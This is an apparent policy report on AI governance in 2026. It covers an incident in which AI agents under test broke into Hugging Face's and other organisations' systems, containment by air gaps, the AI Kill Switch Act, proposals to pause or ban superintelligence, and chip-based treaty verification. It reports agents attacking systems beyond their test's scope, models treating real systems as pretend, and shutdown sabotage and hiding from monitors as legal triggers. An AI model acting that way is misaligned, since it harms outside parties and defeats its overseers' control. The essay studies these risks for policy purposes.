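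Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a stronger version of LeCun's point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He says that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". That is nearly true of Claude, whose instructions didn't limit where it could look. But OpenAI had directed its models to attack test software, not another company.

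If LeCun is right about every case, the incidents would be poor evidence for banning superintelligence but good evidence for the kind of safety law that covers boilers and chemical plants. Several of the world's richest AI developers made preventable mistakes within a few months, and one did not look for them until a competitor had been embarrassed. LeCun's diagnosis also suggests that such rules would work, since a competent inspector can find a test machine wrongly connected to the internet.

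Bad publicity has probably made OpenAI and Anthropic fix the problem for now, as a critic could point out. But it puts less pressure on developers that have not yet had an incident, and containment is getting harder. The Center for AI Safety expects that securing computers well enough to contain such models will take years, while the models' abilities grow much faster. If so, a sandbox that passes inspection this year may not contain next year's models.

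### What isolation would cost

An air gap looks like a modest burden for tests of hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic had both intended to keep these tests off the internet, so physically disconnecting the machines would mostly have enforced a decision they had already made. Developers would have to copy the necessary software onto the isolated machines in advance, which takes time. OpenAI said its tighter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and that all its changes after the breach had caused significant expense and delay.

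Isolation can also make a test less informative. Real attackers use the internet, so a disconnected model may appear weaker than it is. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its danger. One compromise is to build a large imitation of the internet inside the isolated network. But a model that notices the imitation may behave differently, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real systems as pretend ones.

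The first demand would severely limit AI products, because it covers organisations that deploy cyber-capable models as well as those that test them, which now includes every leading developer. Customers reach closed models over the internet, and an agent that cannot go online cannot book a flight or update a website. The scientists say the restriction would apply "initially", and they expect the international body to write standards for connected models. But that body does not exist, and a strict default could keep useful products offline until it does.

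Defenders would lose too. In August OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urges developers to get their best models to hospitals, water companies and similar organisations before attacks become more common. About 100 security professionals had protested in June when the government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arguing that this took the best tools from defenders while adversaries kept building (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). A hospital could still run an open-weight model on an isolated network, but it normally couldn't run a closed one there.

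It would therefore make sense to apply the air gap first to tests and training in which the developer has removed a model's safeguards. OpenAI found that its model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A product with those protections needs limits on what it can do and someone to monitor it, but not the same isolation. No containment standard would stop a criminal from connecting a downloaded open-weight model to whatever he likes.

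### How the AI Kill Switch Act misses the breach that prompted it

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

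Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains how an order would work. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, from blocking some users to a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

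The sponsors said they meant the bill to address incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes a definition that probably excludes that incident. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

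| What the bill requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| The company offers the system to outsiders | True of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model that did most of the damage |
| The company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year | The research model earned nothing, and GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for two days |
| The incident happened outside structured testing | The agents were taking a test, although the damage was elsewhere |

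A government lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of a test once the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and that the revenue rule should count a company's models together. OpenAI could reasonably dispute both arguments, and a company should not need a court case to learn whether it must report an emergency.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving and an agency that received a report every time they succeeded would learn very little. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and end it once a model reaches anyone else's systems. Congress would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this because its suspension power extends to internal use.

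Even a perfect definition would not have stopped this breach, because OpenAI could have shut its models down at any time but did not know it needed to. A kill switch is useful only after someone notices the danger, so monitoring would have helped more. Thierer also worries that companies would treat the legal requirement as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and do nothing more. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

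### Responses from governments

No US federal law specifically governs these models, as NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes. On 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump for a federal investigation with independent auditors, arguing that the breach had shown how little the government could see of the models companies use internally. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their models and report incidents, according to AI Central. The White House still prefers the voluntary accord.

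Foreign governments have reason to want more than that, because an American company's test can reach their computers. NDTV reports that models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites. Global News reports a failed attempt on the website of Library and Archives Canada. The EU maintains that its AI Act is sufficient.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has proposed an international "technology stability board", which he discussed with his G7 counterparts in September. According to Riehl, the board would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and include a system for reporting incidents. It would have more power than the body proposed in the scientists' letter, which would set standards and keep records. It would also need the agreement of the United States, where most of the developers are and where the administration opposes binding rules. A shared registry is a more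 realistic start, because each country could require reports about breaches on its own territory without waiting for the US to agree.

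## Proposals to slow AI development or ban superintelligence

Better containment would make dangerous models safer to test, but companies could still build stronger ones as fast as they liked. Since 2023, four public demands have addressed the pace of development. One asks for no slowdown and another is a draft criminal law, though people often call all four "pause letters" or "bans".

### Four demands compared

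| Demand | Central wording | What it covers | Duration | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | Six months or more | No precise condition; developers would use the time to agree on safety rules |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Indefinite | "Broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" |
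| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" | AI development that AI itself automates | None, since it requests no slowdown yet | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Permanent ban, plus a temporary pause on other advanced AI | The pause ends once a new agency has rules and a review process; the ban has no end |

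The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised the 2023 letter. More than 1,000 people soon signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies would not stop. No leading developer paused, and no government made them. Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, when he signed.

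The same institute launched the 2025 statement on 22 October. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures. The statement was much easier to sign than the 2023 letter because it concerned a technology that did not yet exist, while the letter had asked companies to stop something they were already doing.

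Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. That fits the condition that scientists agree superintelligence is safe, but not the condition that the public supports it. A superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be forbidden if the public did not want it. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. A scientific consensus could take a very long time if it had to include both Bengio and LeCun. No government has adopted the prohibition, though the law firm Pinsent Masons describes a parallel attempt by British legislators.

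"Pacing the Frontier" was an open letter from inside the AI industry. Besides Amodei, the signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, almost a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August, Willison counted 1,324. The signatories explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Granting their request in full would not oblige a government to slow AI development.

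Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could "easily be modified" to do so. This is a lower bar than the 2025 statement's, which requires a system to outperform all humans. The bill would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

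The bill defines a precursor trait as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A system with any one of these traits would be illegal. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so the bill combines a prohibition with licensing.

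Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress and will lapse in January. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

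### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

The most detailed plan for a slowdown came from Anthropic's chief executive, whose own company would have to follow it. Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His two reasons were that AI was now speeding up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he had reached these figures.

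Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk.

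He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

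The second step could be illegal without government help. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint delay of new models might count as such an agreement. The lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws had nevertheless urged the companies to work together. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

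Sam Altman wrote "I agree with Dario" and promised to let in outside evaluators too, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused as well. A leader who expects rivals to refuse can make such a conditional promise without expecting to have to slow down.

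President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He also said "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of decisions about AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this view, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking China to cooperate.

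Some critics who favour regulation distrusted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain if all companies slow down together, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it. Altman and Musk also agreed, which weakens this suspicion a little, since both would be giving up a chance to catch up. But the suspicion is still a good reason for lawmakers, rather than the companies, to set the pace.

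In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. States could add stricter rules. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replied that Amodei asserts that powerful AI can be built safely more than he argues for it. If careful work cannot make superintelligence safe, a speed limit would only delay disaster, and the signatories of the 2025 statement would be right to want a ban.

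Bengio favours a limit on the computing power used for training. Computing power would be easier to measure than the rate of progress in Amodei's second step, because training needs physical chips and electricity.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Most opponents of a slowdown fear that whoever slows down will lose to someone who does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard idea from game theory to AI companies, and it fits countries too. Suppose two sides can each slow down or race. The table shows what one side gets, in arbitrary units.

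| | The other side slows | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side slows | 3 | 1 |
| This side races | 4 | 2 |

Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other slows and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down together. Promises to slow down do not help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

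Inspections backed by penalties can remove the incentive to race. Racing is worth 1 more than slowing in both columns, so slowing becomes the better choice once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1. If the penalty is 5, inspectors need to catch more than a fifth of cheaters, and if it is 2, more than half.

For companies in one country, the government can set the penalty. Suppose a firm would gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a limit on the pace of AI development and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. The highest fine in the FRONTIER Act, $10 million a day, would take about five and a half years to reach that sum, though the bill also includes prison sentences. A law to slow down the industry would need much larger penalties than a law on disclosure.

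No court can fine China or the United States in this way. The most realistic punishment is that the other country starts racing too. In the example, a cheat that is caught early would get 2 instead of 4, so to deter cheating, each country would need a better than even chance of catching the other. It would also have to do so quickly, before the cheat had built a lead the other could not close.

Supporters of a slowdown dispute these payoffs. A lone racer gets 4 only if it can control what it builds. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth −6 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average (80 percent of 4, minus 20 percent of 6), less than the 3 from slowing together. But if the other side races anyway, racing is worth 0.4 and slowing −0.4. With these payoffs, neither side gains by starting a race, but each still does better to race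 if the other does.

This makes an agreement much easier to keep, because each side mainly needs to be confident that the other also sees the danger. A leader who puts the chance of disaster near zero is still playing the original game, and the evidence does not settle who is right. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump said at the September signing of the voluntary White House accord on AI safety that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place.

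The United States could also slow down a little by itself, because it is ahead. If American companies lead by six months and halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead lasts a year, during which the American companies give up six months of progress. A six-month lead allows at most six months of delay, however much the companies slow down, and Amodei wants a year or two.

The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Export controls could also widen the lead, but they would make Chinese leaders more suspicious of American proposals to slow down. The United States may therefore have to choose between a longer lead and a better chance of an agreement.

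### What detection would need

Supporters of a treaty often point to nuclear arms control. Sanders answers the China objection by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each country station inspectors at one of the other's missile factories, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. An AI treaty would need inspections like those in the 1987 treaty, and work on an inspection system would start with the chips.

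It is reasonable to count the most advanced chips because very few factories can make them. Governments could keep a register of where each chip goes and require owners to report sales. To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a coded message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Frankfurt would show that the chip was not in Shanghai, but it would not identify the building.

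Current controls are much looser. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China is also developing its own chips, which an American register would not cover.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with its cooling, can use more electricity than 100,000 American homes, and satellites can detect the buildings and the heat they give off. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

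In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how chips are used to train AI. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would repeat small parts of that training to see whether the results matched the saved copies. Inspectors could choose which chips to check at random. If a secret training run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95 percent of the time.

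If the penalty for cheating on a treaty were twice the gain, a 95 percent chance of detection would easily deter it. But if there is an even chance that the cheater uses unregistered chips, which inspectors never sample, the chance of detection falls to about 48 percent. The expected penalty is then slightly less than the gain, so cheating is worthwhile again. A treaty therefore depends more on finding hidden chips than on perfecting inspections at known sites.

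An international agency would have to run the inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear sites for decades, but Iraq still hid a weapons programme from it until 1991. Instruments can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material because the fuel normally contains a much smaller share of the fissile type of uranium. AI is harder to inspect in this respect, because no instrument can distinguish a training run for a useful medical model from one for a dangerous general model. Developers would also fear that inspectors might steal their model weights or methods.

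No such agency or treaty exists, nor does a complete register of chips. Researchers have proposed ways to check a training run without exposing its secrets, but nobody has shown that they work between rival governments. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for this missing work. A limit on automated AI research would be even harder to verify, because a company can spread that research over thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary programming. Embedded evaluators might notice it at Anthropic, but the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's evaluators into their leading laboratories.

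### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI for several years without limiting it. Their officials first met formally to discuss its risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went slightly further in Washington in September 2026, when they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. It could also give officials practice in sharing sensitive facts, which they would need for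 any later treaty.

Neither leader offered to slow AI development. Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. If Trump is right about China, both governments are choosing to race, and American restraint would let China gain ground. But neither government has tested what the other would accept, so China's refusal of an American company's plan is weak evidence of how it would respond to a formal offer from the American government.

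### The cost of waiting

A slowdown would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If stronger AI would save 10 million lives a year, then on a simple count of lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points (10 million divided by a world population of 8.2 billion). People who think extinction is very unlikely, or who doubt that researchers would use the year well, could reasonably reject the delay.

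Signatories of the 2025 statement answer that medicine does not need superintelligence. They want companies to build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. This would keep some of the benefits, but nobody knows how many, because a general system might find cures that specialised tools would miss.

The delay would also affect only new frontier models. Hospitals and laboratories have barely begun to use the existing ones, and new drugs would still need clinical trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use this point to argue that AI will change the world gradually. If they are right, delaying new models by a year would postpone most cures by less than a year, so their argument for staying calm about AI also implies that a slowdown would do less harm.

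### Definitions and cheaper training

Reason criticizes the ban bill for covering systems that already exist. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursor traits. By the sponsors' description, it would outlaw the leading companies' current products. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the bill also forbids possession, a researcher who had downloaded an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities could face those penalties.

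The sponsors might answer that they mean to stop today's most dangerous systems. They justified the bill partly by citing the summer's breaches, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all once promised to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Stopping those systems is a coherent policy, but it would be a ban on current frontier AI, which voters who hear "superintelligence" will not expect. No one should risk 20 years in prison over the phrase "could lead to", which Congress could replace with a list of measurable abilities.

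Casar's narrower bill would need equally careful drafting. The ban bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so a rule would have to specify how much automation is allowed. It could require human approval before an AI system starts a large training run. Inspectors could check this more easily than whether a model had "greatly" accelerated research.

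A compute limit avoids these definitions but becomes weaker as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a fixed limit will permit a model that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic recognised the problem in June, when it proposed rules for large developers that use more than 10^25 operations, with a yearly review and an eventual move to capability tests.

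Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but would then have to supervise more and more universities and small companies. A limit on the chips available for research might last longer, because developers also need computing power to find better methods, but it would slow useful research too.

A short pause on training, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, might lead to a jump in capabilities when it ended, because companies could keep buying chips during the pause and then use them all at once. Restricting new data centres would reduce this problem. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would halt their construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public. But this would also limit computing power for ordinary AI services, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to stop a few dangerous training runs.

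### Power in the hands of the state

Some conservatives accept that superintelligence may be dangerous but fear the agency that would ban it. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* objects that a cabinet department would decide which systems may proceed, order developers to remove abilities and supervise the destruction of banned models. It likens the proposed agency to the loss-making Postal Service and Amtrak, a comparison it admits proves little. Its warning about politics is more convincing, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will and the bill's board of scientific experts would only advise. The secret vetting of AI companies' customers in 2026 showed how officials may behave when nobody can see their criteria.

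Supporters reply that without a ban, a few unelected company leaders would make the decision. They are right that someone will hold this power either way. But a government that could ban advanced AI for everyone but its own military would be more dangerous than any company. A ban should therefore cover government projects too, and the agency enforcing it would need the same court review as a licensing authority.

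### What the public wants

Americans have generally supported slower AI development in polls. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause soon after the 2023 letter, and YouGov ran a poll that summer for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked related questions in 2025.

| When | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
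| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities: 2,444 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute: 1,001 US voters | Slow down or speed up AI development? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Spring 2025 | Gallup: 3,128 US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
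| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute: 2,000 US adults | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | 64% yes |

The wording of poll questions affects the results. YouGov asked about the 2023 pause in several ways and found support of 58 to 61 percent, noticeably more than Rethink Priorities did. Campaigners also overstate their results. After 5 percent of respondents supported unregulated development in the Future of Life Institute's poll, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He was counting everyone who was unsure or who wanted rapid but regulated progress as an opponent of the race.

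The pollsters did not ask people to accept a specific downside, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead, and they asked all of these questions before the events of 2026. People may also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times reports that in a recent poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. The polls are good evidence that politicians can support stricter rules without losing many votes, but they do not show that a majority would still support a ban if China refused to join.
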